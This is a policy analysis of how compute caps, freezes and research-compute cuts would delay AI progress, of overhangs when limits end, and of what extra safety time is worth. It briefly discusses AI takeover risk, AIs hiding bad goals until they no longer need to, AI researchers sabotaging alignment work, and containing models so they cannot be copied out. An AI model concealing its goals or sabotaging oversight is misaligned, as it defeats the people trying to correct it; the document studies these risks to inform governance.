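1. The horizon and compute both grew at steady rates. In the model, this means that a 1 per cent increase in effective compute always lengthens the horizon by the same percentage, γ. So the growth rate of Y is γ × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A).
2. Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of methods, k × E^λ / A^β. This rate settles down only when the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which happens when A grows at λ/β times the rate of E.
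3. If companies keep dividing their compute between training and experiments in the same proportion, C and E both grow as fast as total R&D compute. Therefore:

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of R&D compute

Everything before the last term is constant, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the horizon's growth rate. The horizon then doubles every 14 months instead of every seven.

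Whitfill and colleagues tested the first step on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members were trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. A single value of γ explained about 91 per cent of the variation within each family, or 95 per cent after a correction for how evenly developers had balanced parameters and data. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks.

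They then applied the model to OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute, in which growth stays close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. AI would complete one-month tasks with 50 per cent reliability in 2029 if compute kept growing as before, and in 2033 with the projected slowdown. For 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years.

A limit delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth slows. Suppose compute growth drops to a third of its old rate three years from now. A milestone that was four years away would then take six years, a delay of two years. One that was six years away would take 12 years, a delay of six.

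In this forecast, compute growth slows because of budgets, not a law. According to Epoch AI, one reason to expect a slowdown is that larger projects take longer to build. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost at once and buy tens of thousands in about half a year. A new data centre takes one to two years, and a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of waiting. At the 2025 growth rate, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but these waits would delay that until around 2035. Companies can sometimes build much faster, as xAI did when it finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days. But if compute growth is going to slow anyway, a legal limit would add less delay.

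The forecast can't be tested yet, because its two paths hardly differ before 2028. Progress so far has at least kept up with the old trend. Counting back from 2029 at one doubling every seven months puts AI at tasks of a full working day between mid-2026 and mid-2027. The best models of late 2026 often finish software tasks that long or longer.

The model's weakest point is its assumption that only experimental compute improves methods. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AIs that do research build better AI researchers and progress accelerates without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues say their model holds only until this acceleration begins.

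AI may already have begun to accelerate AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discusses METR's investigation into how much Anthropic's own AI speeds up its research. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the company crosses a threshold when overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In documents for its public share offering, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this investigation, concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

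If Cotra is right, capability can grow faster than compute, and slower compute growth would delay AGI by less than Whitfill and colleagues calculated. Barnett's finding that researchers could have made about half of a list of past discoveries with very little compute supports the same conclusion. But AIs that do research also need chips, so a limit on all R&D compute would reduce the number a company could run, though each one would become more useful as models improved.

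### If research compute falls tenfold

A 2026 forum analysis uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, which includes AI systems that do research, to estimate what happens when a company loses 90% of its R&D compute. In this scenario, the company cuts compute for experiments, AI research agents and training runs by the same proportion.

The analysis measures capability K as the effective compute that has gone into the company's best model so far. P is the number of operations a year that the company spends on training, and S is the efficiency of its methods:

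dK/dt = P × S

This equation applies new methods only to new training. A simpler equation that multiplied all past training by the efficiency of today's methods would be misleading here. If the cut also reduced past training tenfold, the company's existing model would suddenly become less capable. If the cut applied only to new training, every new method would improve the existing model without further training, and the cut would slow progress by only about half or less.

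The relative growth rate of capability is P × S / K. Just after the cut, P is a tenth of what it was and S and K are unchanged, so capability grows a tenth as fast. Growth then partly recovers, because methods keep improving while capability hardly grows. Eventually capability grows at the same rate as the efficiency of methods.

Methods improve at a relative rate of R / S^b, where R is research effort, S is the current level of the methods, and b measures how much harder further improvements become as S rises. If research effort has an elasticity of e to compute, a tenfold cut in compute reduces research effort by a factor of 10^e. A company with a tenth of the compute would then do a tenth as much research if e is 1, and about a third as much if e is 0.5.

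The slowdown N comes from comparing the company after the cut with the same company without it, when each reaches a given capability.

1. Capability is the same in both cases, but after the cut P is ten times smaller and growth is N times slower. Since growth is P × S / K, the company must have methods that are 10/N times as efficient to reach the same capability.
2. More efficient methods are harder to improve, by a factor of (10/N)^b. Combined with the loss of research effort, this gives N = 10^e × (10/N)^b.
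3. Solving for N gives:

N = 10^((e + b)/(1 + b))

If e = 0.6 and b = 0.8, for example, the exponent is 1.4/1.8, or about 0.78, so progress is six times slower. This slowdown combines two effects. Research effort falls to a quarter, and the next improvement becomes 1.5 times harder because the company needs methods 1.7 times as efficient to reach the same capability. Multiplying the two effects gives 4 × 1.5 = 6.

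Simulations across the AI Futures Project's range of assumptions also give a median slowdown of about six, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8. The formula explains why the range is not wider. N approaches 10 if ideas become extremely hard to find, and is 10^e if they do not become harder at all.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the current rate of algorithmic progress. The forecasters estimated another important input, the elasticity, by polling AI researchers, so the answer rests partly on opinion. The date of the cut matters less. If it comes two years before AI can fully automate programming, the median falls to about five. The analysis also treats all training as one continuous run, so the company never has to start from scratch. Starting over would take much longer with a tenth of the compute, so a real cut would probably slow progress somewhat more than the analysis estimates.

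The sixfold figure is relative to compute staying at its old level. A company that would otherwise have kept buying chips would also lose that growth, so the cut would slow it by more than a factor of six.

### Freezes and limits on single runs

Freezing compute at its current level has a large effect when compute has been growing fast. In one run of the AI Futures Project's model, AI fully automates programming in 2030 if compute keeps growing. If compute for training and experiments stops growing at the start of 2027, this happens in 2039, 12 years after the freeze instead of three. Getting from automated programming to superintelligence then takes well over five years instead of 16 months.

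That run used the assumptions of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, and the result depends heavily on when the freeze begins. Kokotajlo's median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher is now May 2027. On that forecast, a freeze in 2027 would begin much closer to the milestone and delay it much less.

The formula from Whitfill and colleagues describes only the long run. Read literally, it implies that a freeze would eventually stop the time horizon from growing. In their second equation, methods continue to improve under a freeze, but at a falling rate. They estimate that methods now improve about 3.5-fold a year. If β is 1, so that the rate halves each time methods become twice as good, methods would become six times as good over four years of frozen compute, compared with 150 times as good without the freeze.

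A cap on single training runs is weaker than a freeze because companies can keep adding experiments and AI research agents. In the first step of the derivation above, the cap stops the growth in C but not in A. If training compute would otherwise grow fivefold a year and methods improve 3.5-fold, better methods account for 44 per cent of the growth in effective compute. A cap at today's largest run would then make progress about 2.3 times slower, and the time horizon would double every 16 months. A company could reduce this slowdown by moving chips from training to experiments. The slowdown would be greater if the best new methods worked only in runs above the cap.

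| Limit | What keeps growing | Estimated slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on single runs at today's largest size | Compute for experiments and AI agents; methods improve at full speed | about 2.3-fold |
| Freeze on compute for training and experiments | Methods, at a falling rate | about 4-fold, in one run starting in 2027 |
| Tenfold cut in all R&D compute | Methods, more slowly still | about 6-fold compared with a freeze |

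The three estimates use different assumptions, so nobody can simply multiply them together. Their order is more reliable than their size.

For this reason, several supporters of a slowdown prefer to limit research as a whole. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that pacing works much better if it slows the discovery of methods instead of only delaying training runs. If companies keep finding better methods while they wait for permission to train, each approved run can produce a sudden jump in capabilities, and China could steal the methods before they are used. The June 2026 forum post *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* also recommends a hard cap on total R&D compute and finds significant downsides in six-month pauses on training runs.

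### Estimates for the 2026 proposals

The AI Futures Project has published rough estimates for two of the limits proposed in 2026. Larsen and Dean expect a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 to gain a year, which they think is "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover. Lifland and colleagues put the gain from California's SB 27 at "quite optimistically, a year or so", though the bill still leaves its limits blank.

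The formula for a tenfold cut gives a rough check on the first estimate. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company spends 64 per cent of its compute on capabilities research, so a 15 per cent cap is a 4.3-fold cut. With e = 0.6 and b = 0.8, this makes progress about 3.1 times slower. The cap would gain one year if the acceleration was about six months away, which is close to what the group believes. Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman AI researcher is May 2027, and the medians of the colleagues who wrote the SB 27 analysis are later in 2027. The estimated delay is short mainly because the group thinks the acceleration is so near.

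A forecaster who expects slower progress should expect a longer delay from the same cap. *AI Takeoff*, by the LessWrong user ronbodkin (2026), adapts the AI Futures Project's model by separating two kinds of research judgement: knowing which results from small experiments will hold up in large ones, and knowing whether a better score reflects something of real value. The second is harder to train because nobody can measure success quickly, so ronbodkin assumes that AI acquires it one-sixth as fast as the first.

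This one change moves the forecast for AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from June 2027 to February 2029. The table applies the same 3.1-fold slowdown to both dates, starting in January 2027.

| How fast AI learns to judge real value | Forecast without a cap | Delay from the cap |
|---|---|---|
| As fast as other research judgement | June 2027 | about a year |
| A sixth as fast | February 2029 | more than four years |

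The longer delay is too optimistic if the cap is a fixed percentage of a company's compute, because the cap then rises as the company's compute grows. In ronbodkin's model, compute is projected to grow about 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, 15 per cent of a company's compute after about 17 months would equal 64 per cent of its compute at the start.

SB 27's limits would not start until 1 April 2027. A threefold slowdown starting then would delay the superhuman AI researcher by only about three months if Kokotajlo's median date is right, though it would also slow later stages. Lifland and colleagues list "too little slowdown, too late" as one of their two main concerns about the bill.

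The type of limit also determines when the extra time comes. Lifland and colleagues modelled their August proposal as a 10 per cent cap. The proposal leaves 5 per cent of compute for capabilities research, and they assumed that side benefits from its safety research would add another 5 per cent. Most of the extra time under this cap came while AI was still relatively weak. A rule that let companies do research only with models at least nine months old allowed faster progress early on and slower progress later.

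Lifland and colleagues would prefer the extra time to come late, when the dangers are greater and AI can help more with safety work. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) nevertheless rate a compute cap as equal to or slightly better than a waiting period.

All these estimates for actual proposals come from one group that wants a slowdown, and most come from one forecasting model. The group has little reason to understate the delay, which makes its modest estimate of a year for a national limit more believable. It thinks an international agreement could gain years and perhaps decades, but that estimate assumes the agreement holds and isn't based on a calculation of how compute affects progress.

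### US chip controls on China

The closest real example of a compute limit is the American restriction on selling advanced AI chips to China, which began in October 2022. According to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, but its research lead is only a few months. The compute gap between companies can be even larger. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

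In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that Chinese companies were four to eight months behind in capability. The formula for a compute cut implies a much wider gap. With e = 0.6 and b = 0.8, a company with a ninth of the compute should progress about 5.5 times more slowly. Chinese companies would then fall nearly ten months further behind every year, and after four years of controls they would be more than three years behind.

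Copying probably explains much of the difference, because the formula describes a company that has to find its own methods. A cap on every leading company would leave followers with no new American models to learn from. The small gap between China and the United States is therefore weak evidence against a worldwide cap, but stronger evidence that limiting one country does little to hold it back while others keep advancing.

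The controls also differ from a cap in how much compute they remove. Some Chinese companies may have used smuggled chips and so have more compute than sales records suggest. American companies would have outspent many Chinese ones even without the controls, so the controls did not cause all of the ninefold difference.

Compute may matter more in future than it has so far. Parrack expects the American advantage in chips to lead increasingly to faster AI progress, because a country with more chips can run more automated researchers and experiments at once. Most of the evidence from the chip controls comes from years when people did nearly all of the research.

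## What happens when a limit is lifted

The unused progress that builds up under a limit is called an overhang. *Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 post from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, measures it by how far the leading companies could quickly raise their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and the law let them. In an older sense, described in *Computing Overhang*, the unused resource was always hardware, and the danger was that somebody would suddenly find an algorithm that made full use of it.

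### Unused chips, methods and models

Almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang, as Larsen and colleagues point out, but different limits leave different things unused.

A cap on training runs mainly causes chips to build up. Companies keep buying them to serve customers and run experiments, and when the cap ends they can combine them for a much larger run. Most new methods don't build up this way, because developers can use them in runs below the cap, except for methods that work only at large scale. A cap on the share of compute spent on research also leaves chips that a company could switch back to research when the cap ends.

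A perplexity limit mainly leaves behind unused training methods. Researchers keep finding better ways to train, but the company is not allowed to train a model good enough to benefit fully from them. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Anthropic raised this problem about limits on pretraining.

Anthropic's other worry was that companies would rely more on reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. Relying on it more would leave a smaller overhang, because companies would use the gains immediately, but it would also weaken the limit. According to Lorica, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

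Under a waiting period, a company has already trained a better model than the one it may use for research, so if the rule lapses, it can switch to its newest model the same day. A ban on releasing models to the public would have a similar effect, since companies would still learn from training them.

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* argues that reducing one overhang, whether in hardware, software or investment, can enlarge another. For example, if researchers stopped improving methods, the first AGI would need more chips, and its owner could use those chips to run more copies of it as AI researchers.

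### A two-year freeze

A simple example shows how much of a delay survives the end of a limit. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and better methods add another factor of three, so effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Suppose also that AI becomes dangerous at 100 times today's effective compute. Without a limit, it reaches that level after t years, where:

15^t = 100, so t = ln 100 / ln 15 = 1.7

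Suppose governments freeze the size of training runs for two years while companies keep buying chips and improving methods. By the end, better methods have raised the best legal model's effective compute to 3² = 9 times today's level, and companies have enough chips for runs 5² = 25 times larger. When the freeze ends, effective compute jumps from 9 to 225 times today's level, the same level it would have reached without the freeze.

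With the freeze, AI reaches the danger level after 2.0 years instead of 1.7, and the first large model after the freeze has more than twice the effective compute of the danger level. If the danger level were 10,000 times today's effective compute, AI would reach it after 3.4 years with or without the freeze.

The result changes if the freeze also stops the growth of chips or methods.

| What keeps growing during the freeze | Effective compute just before and after the freeze ends | Danger level arrives after | Delay |
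|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and methods | 9, then 225 | 2.0 years | 0.3 years |
| Chips only | 1, then 25 | 2.5 years | 0.8 years |
| Methods only | 9, with no jump | 2.9 years | 1.2 years |
| Neither | 1, with no jump | 3.7 years | 2.0 years |

A limit causes a lasting delay only if it slows the growth of chips or the improvement of methods. Growth in chips supplies 59 per cent (ln 5 / ln 15) of the growth in effective compute, so stopping it for two years delays every later milestone by 1.2 years. Stopping improvement in methods for two years adds 0.8 years to that delay. A freeze that stops neither delays only the models that would have appeared before it ended.

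The example probably exaggerates how fully companies could catch up. It assumes that training compute grows only because companies get more chips, but they also devote a larger share of their chips to training. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that this shift could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another one to two years, even if the total stock of chips grew more slowly. Large training runs also take months, which would delay even a full return to the old path.

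Companies also learn from training large models, so a run of 10^28 FLOP would go better if the developer had completed one of 10^27 the year before, as *Cruxes for overhang* points out. Better models bring in revenue, investors and talented staff, and they help with research, so a company that hasn't advanced for two years has less of each. The post compares two extremes: a company returns at once to the path it would have followed without the cap, or it resumes at the old rate from where it stopped. The writer expects the truth to lie in between but doesn't know where. One way to estimate this is to ask how much worse a model of GPT-4's size would have been if somebody had trained it in 2018.

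A freeze might also change how fast methods improve. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a freeze that covered experiments would slow the discovery of better methods and so add to the lasting delay. A freeze on large training runs alone would not restrict those experiments.

A cap might even speed up the discovery of efficient methods. In a LessWrong discussion of *Cruxes for overhang*, one commenter suggested that companies short of compute would look harder for such methods, some of which would also work in larger training runs. Capabilities could then end up higher than if compute had kept growing. The post's writer was sceptical, because companies already have strong reasons to look for these methods.

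### The argument that a pause would backfire

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose made the best-known case that a pause would be dangerous because of what happens after it ends. She assumed that a realistic pause would not cover hardware, because graphics chips have many other uses. Chip performance per dollar had been doubling about every 2.5 years. At that rate, it would be 16 times higher after a ten-year pause and 256 times higher after a twenty-year pause. Belrose argued that if governments then lifted the pause all at once, AI capabilities would jump.

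Belrose thinks such jumps account for almost all the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals. When progress is gradual, researchers can find and correct faults in each model and use well-tested models to help make the next one safe. After a jump, the new model may be far more capable than anything people could use to check it. OpenAI's Sam Altman had made a similar argument in an interview, saying the way to solve the problem was to learn early and keep "limiting the number of one-shot-to-get-it-right scenarios that we have".

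Belrose also expected politics to make the jump worse. Countries outside the pause would keep advancing, which would limit how long it could last. As they caught up, pressure to lift the pause quickly would grow, and the public debate would have little to do with the state of safety research.

The 16-fold figure includes only cheaper chips, while the freeze example also includes bigger budgets. Which is more realistic depends on whether companies would keep building data centres they could not use for larger training runs. If they kept spending flat during a two-year freeze, the only hardware gain would be a 1.7-fold improvement in chips. Effective compute would then jump from 9 to about 16 times today's level when the freeze ended, and would reach the danger level after 2.7 years. Today's companies could probably justify building much more than that, because they also need chips to serve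 customers.

Belrose compares a pause with a future in which AI improves gradually. That seemed a reasonable default in 2023, because each further gain in capability took a larger increase in compute. It is less certain now, because AI is speeding up AI research. If progress is about to accelerate anyway, the jump after a pause may be no more abrupt than progress without a pause.

A critic who debated Belrose on the Effective Altruism Forum agreed that pausing and then removing every limit would make a sudden jump more likely, but objected to the assumption that a pause would end that way. Larsen and colleagues accept that an overhang is a real drawback, but argue that it makes a limit harmful overall only if the faster progress later does more harm than the extra time does good.

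Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, offers a way to apply this test. The model follows one company through the same 18-month period as Gan's model of racing companies, with research capacity doubling every year as compute grows. If it pauses for d months, starting in month z, a milestone it would have reached in month t arrives instead in month t′:

2^(t′/12) = 2^(t/12) + 2^(z/12) × (2^(d/12) − 1)

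A 12-month pause at the start delays the final milestone by only about five months, from month 18 to month 23, because the company resumes with four times the compute and covers in 11 months what would have taken 18. After a three-year pause, the same progress takes 3.6 months.

In this model, faster progress after an early pause can lower the risk. Even if researchers learn nothing about safety during a 12-month pause at the start, the chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. Part of the risk builds up each month a capable model is in use, and the company spends fewer months with its most dangerous models. During the pause, it runs only a weak model, which adds little risk. A pause that starts after month 12.8 increases the risk unless researchers learn something useful, because the company spends the whole year with a much more dangerous model.

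Gan's result depends on the assumption that each step up in capability is equally dangerous however quickly the company takes it. Belrose would reject that assumption, and Gan acknowledges that catching up could add risk if a hurried step is more dangerous than a slow one. Nobody has measured how the danger depends on speed, so the model can't resolve the dispute.

### Overhangs in other technologies

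AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for historical cases of overhang in several hundred graphs of technological progress. An overhang would appear as a clear trend, then a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a law, then unusually rapid growth because the technology's main input had kept improving during the pause.

Land speed records came closest to returning to their old trend after an interruption. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry, and did not properly resume until 1963. In the meantime, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. Once someone put one in a car, records rose extremely fast for two years, but they did not quite reach the old trend and soon stalled again. Few people had spent much money on the problem, and someone might have built a jet car earlier if there had been more interest.

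Other cases failed in different ways:

- The capacity of optical cables paused and then caught up with its trend, but the cause was technical. The next generation of cables needed three design changes at once. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts, as new designs replaced ones that had reached their limits.
- The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933 while industry in general improved. AI Impacts found no good price data, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in cost.
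- Safety rules made American nuclear plants much more expensive after the 1960s. Supporters of nuclear power hope that looser rules would bring costs back to the level of the 1960s, but they do not expect costs to drop at once to where the old trend would have taken them.

A LessWrong discussion of the search added the US Navy between the world wars as a possible partial case. The other great powers' navies showed no such pattern, and the size of a fleet depends more on international tensions than on technology.

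AI Impacts suggests three reasons why overhangs are rare. First, governments seldom repeal restrictions completely. In 1974, for example, biologists halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and resumed a year later under strict guidelines. Second, a ban drives away investors and students, who may not return. Third, if the banned technology accounts for much of the demand for an input, that input improves more slowly. AI is one of the main markets for advanced chips, so a strict limit on AI could slow chip development.

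The search is good evidence that catching up is not automatic, but it contains few cases of an important technology that an outside force stopped and later released. One reader of the AI Impacts post objected that most technologies depend mainly on research into the technology itself, which a ban stops, while AI may depend mainly on computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. AI Impacts' reasons also apply better to a long, strict ban than to a two-year freeze during which companies continue to sell AI and expect to resume.

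### Gradual lifting and lasting limits

According to *Cruxes for overhang*, rapid progress will follow a limit only if companies can catch up and the limit ends suddenly or fails. It could end suddenly because it expires, a court strikes it down, or a government panics about a foreign rival. The post therefore recommends deciding in advance what will replace the limit, such as safety audits of training runs or a limit that rises gradually.

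Suppose that after the two-year freeze in the example, governments let the maximum run grow fivefold a year, its old rate, instead of removing the limit. The largest run would not suddenly jump in size, and it would reach the danger level 2.9 years after the freeze began instead of 2.0, just as if companies had stopped adding chips during the freeze. If the maximum grew tenfold a year, the largest run would reach the danger level 2.7 years after the freeze began, and companies could use all their chips about 4.6 years after it ended.

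Belrose replies that a phase-out solves only part of the problem, because the hardware that companies may legally use would still improve faster than it would have without a pause. This is true of any schedule that eventually closes the gap between what the rules allow and what the hardware can do. Raising the limit at the old rate would avoid the faster growth but never close the gap, so if the rules collapsed, companies could always do a training run 25 times larger than the limit had allowed.

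Some supporters of slower development would avoid a full stop for this reason. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI and resume later from a worse position, but that governments could usefully adjust the pace of development, slowing it when institutions can't keep up. Lifland and colleagues suggest raising or lowering compute limits as auditors measure how fast capabilities are growing.

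An international agreement could leave the largest overhang because it could last longest. Lifland and colleagues compare the unused compute to "dry tinder" that could feed a very fast takeoff if the agreement dissolved. The AI Futures Project's proposed agreement, Plan A, therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction". In Gan's summary, the United States and China would make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Gan suggests scheduling an earlier restart as one way to deal with having less and less time to respond to cheating.

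If a limit lasts and nobody can evade it, an overhang does no harm, because nobody can use it. But the longer the limit lasts, the larger the possible jump when it is lifted, which may make governments afraid to lift it.

Supporters of Plan A criticise MIRI's agreement for lacking an exit plan. They accept that a halt might have to last decades but don't assume that it must. They worry that a country will withdraw or circumstances will change during such a long halt, and report that such agreements often broke down in war games. They would rather keep developing AI up to the most capable systems people can still control, and use those systems for safety research. In their view, MIRI's restrictions would slow the research needed to end the halt safely.

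Defenders of the MIRI agreement reply that it provides a way out, because the international body it creates could relax the rules once developers had convincing evidence of safety. They think officials at that time could set the conditions better than people writing today. They also expect the body to grant researchers more compute if safety work needed it, and say that a government able to enforce a halt could also choose a slow restart. Plan A's supporters answer that if the body began approving more capable AI, the agreement would become something close to Plan A. The two sides still disagree about how capable AI should be when the halt begins, and about whether an AI capable of solving the hardest safety problems would already be too dangerous to trust with them.

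## What the extra time is worth

In their 2022 post *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*, Akash Wasil, Olivia Jimenez and Thomas Larsen argued that many people who wanted to make AI safe should try to delay AGI instead of doing technical research. A delay gives every researcher more time, whereas another researcher adds only one person's work. If 500 people work on AI safety, a one-day delay adds 500 days of work, more than one person does in a year.

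This calculation treats every day of work as equally useful. A day may be worth much less if the important research needs models that don't exist yet, or if companies spend the time on something else.

### What the time is needed for

Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, thinks a few months would probably not be enough to make superintelligence safe. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he points out that an AI with bad goals might hide them until it no longer needed to, so researchers can't rely on testing to find and fix faults. Developers may also have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and restart training with a different design. These steps must happen one after another, so hiring more people would not speed them up much. Kokotajlo doubts that even ten years would be enough if only humans did the research.

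A common objection to a cap is that safety researchers need the most capable models. Before AGI exists, they can study only weaker systems, and they don't know which methods will produce it. A cap would delay the danger from AGI, but it would also delay the time when researchers could test the real system and use it to speed up their work.

But today's models already present unsolved problems. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

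Researchers can work on that problem without a stronger model. The review also supports a cap more directly, because if the risk is low only because models have limited ability, more capable models will remove that protection unless something replaces it. But the case for early research depends on whether methods developed on today's models would still work on an AGI, which METR did not test.

Governments need time too, and it is easier to estimate how long some of their work will take. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that it would take one or two years to prepare the equipment for the United States and China to monitor each other's data centres. MIRI expected an international agreement to take about as long to come into force. A delay of a year or two could therefore make inspections possible even if it left the hardest technical problems unsolved. This work does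 not depend on stronger models, and governments have to finish it before they need the inspections.

### Greenblatt's five plans

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, has estimated how the risk changes with the time and effort available. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes four levels of political will, plus a Plan E in which almost nobody makes an effort. Charbel Raphael, a critic of the framework, put Greenblatt's figures into a table like this one:

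| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work | Chance of this situation | Chance of AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, in close cooperation | 10 years | 5% | 7% |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | 10% | 13% |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | 25% | 20% |
| D | A small team inside a company | Almost none | 45% | 45% |
| E | Almost nobody | None | 15% | 75% |

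Weighting each risk by the chance of its situation gives a total of about 38 per cent.

In these estimates, the first extra months reduce risk far more than the last years. Risk falls by about 4.5 percentage points for each extra year between the midpoints of Plans C and B, and by less than one point a year between B and A. The largest drops are at the bottom of the table, where risk falls by 30 points from E to D, when a small team inside a company starts work on the problem, and by 25 from D to C, when a company's leaders decide to spend a few months on safety.

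The plans differ in more than time, so the table can't isolate the value of an extra year. A government willing to arrange a ten-year delay would probably also pay for more research and better security. The figures are one researcher's judgement. Charbel Raphael doubts that the United States could get the time in Plan B while competing with China, and Greenblatt, in a brief reply, mentioned sabotaging Chinese AI companies.

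An American cap would resemble Plan B, and an international cap would resemble Plan A. Greenblatt puts the combined chance of these two situations at only 15 per cent and concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. Someone who thinks a binding law is more likely than that would put more effort into a cap.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes how a ten-year delay might go. Its scenario is called Plan A, like Greenblatt's most ambitious plan. In it, an agreement between the United States and China moves the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough for the world to be ready.

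The two countries keep improving AI under a shared ceiling until the mid-2030s, then pause when their AIs match top human experts. Astral Codex Ten, whose writer contributed to the scenario, gives two reasons for stopping there. Expert-level AIs may be similar enough to today's that existing alignment methods would mostly work. If those methods fail, people could probably still contain the AIs in secure data centres, with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Neither safeguard would be enough for a superintelligence.

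During the pause, billions of copies of AI models work on alignment. This answers the objection that safety research needs capable models, because the plan allows the most capable AI that people can still control. But the AIs doing the research may have bad goals and sabotage it, so part of the early work is to make them trustworthy enough to help. Kokotajlo thinks that a billion aligned AIs, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, could plausibly finish the work in a few years.

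The AI Futures Project also has reasons not to wait much longer. It estimates that China could hide about 1.5 per cent of its chips, and that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to reach a dangerous level. Treaties can also collapse, as the START nuclear agreements did after about thirty years.

*A short summary of AI 2040* quotes passages in which the authors say they would prefer a complete halt if they expected the agreement to last and thought stronger AI would add little to safety research. Their choice therefore depends on the same question as the case for a low cap, which would stop AI well before the expert level.

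In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, some readers wanted a much longer delay. One wanted to use it to raise human intelligence, so that more capable people could decide what to build. Kokotajlo replied that substantially raising the whole population's intelligence within 30 years was almost impossible. A contributor to the scenario suggested heavily restricting the supply of computing while letting algorithms improve, which might gain 15 to 30 years.

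Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if governments adopt Plan A, about twice Greenblatt's figure for a similar delay. The authors give the plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* questions whether the agreement would last, because both governments would have to stay convinced that racing would be disastrous, even as presidents and public opinion change. If it ended early, researchers might have done much less than ten years of work, with only weak AIs to help them.

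### Bostrom's case against a long delay

Delay also has a downside, because about 170,000 people die every day and a superintelligence might cure many of the diseases that kill them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) weighs this downside against the risk from AI, and compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

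Bostrom assumes that people now alive have an average of 40 years left, and that a safe superintelligence would raise this to 1,400. If the only choice were between launching it now and never, launching would increase life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97 per cent. Waiting is a better option if the risk is falling. Expected years of life, L, then depend on the launch date t:

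L(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P(t)) / m₁

The first term is the life people can expect before the launch, and the second is the life they can expect after it. The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it, and P(t) is the chance that the launch kills everyone.

Suppose safety research lowers P by 10 per cent a year. In continuous terms, it falls at a rate of k = −ln 0.9, or 0.105. L is highest when:

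k × P = m₀ × (1 − P) − m₁

The left side is the benefit of waiting another year, and the right side is the loss, mainly from people who die before the launch. If P is 50 per cent, waiting reduces the risk by 5.3 percentage points a year and causes a loss equivalent to 1.2 points, so waiting is better. The two sides are equal when P is 18.6 per cent. P takes ln(50/18.6) / 0.105, or 9.4 years, to fall from 50 per cent to that level.

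*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these delays for the same rate of safety progress:

| Risk at the start | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best delay | none | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years | 15.9 years |

Even after the longest of these delays, the superintelligence people launched would have nearly a one in five chance of killing everyone. The best delay depends heavily on how fast safety research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by half each year, the best delay is 3.9 years. If it falls by only 1 per cent a year, the best choice is to launch immediately, because waiting reduces the risk so little.

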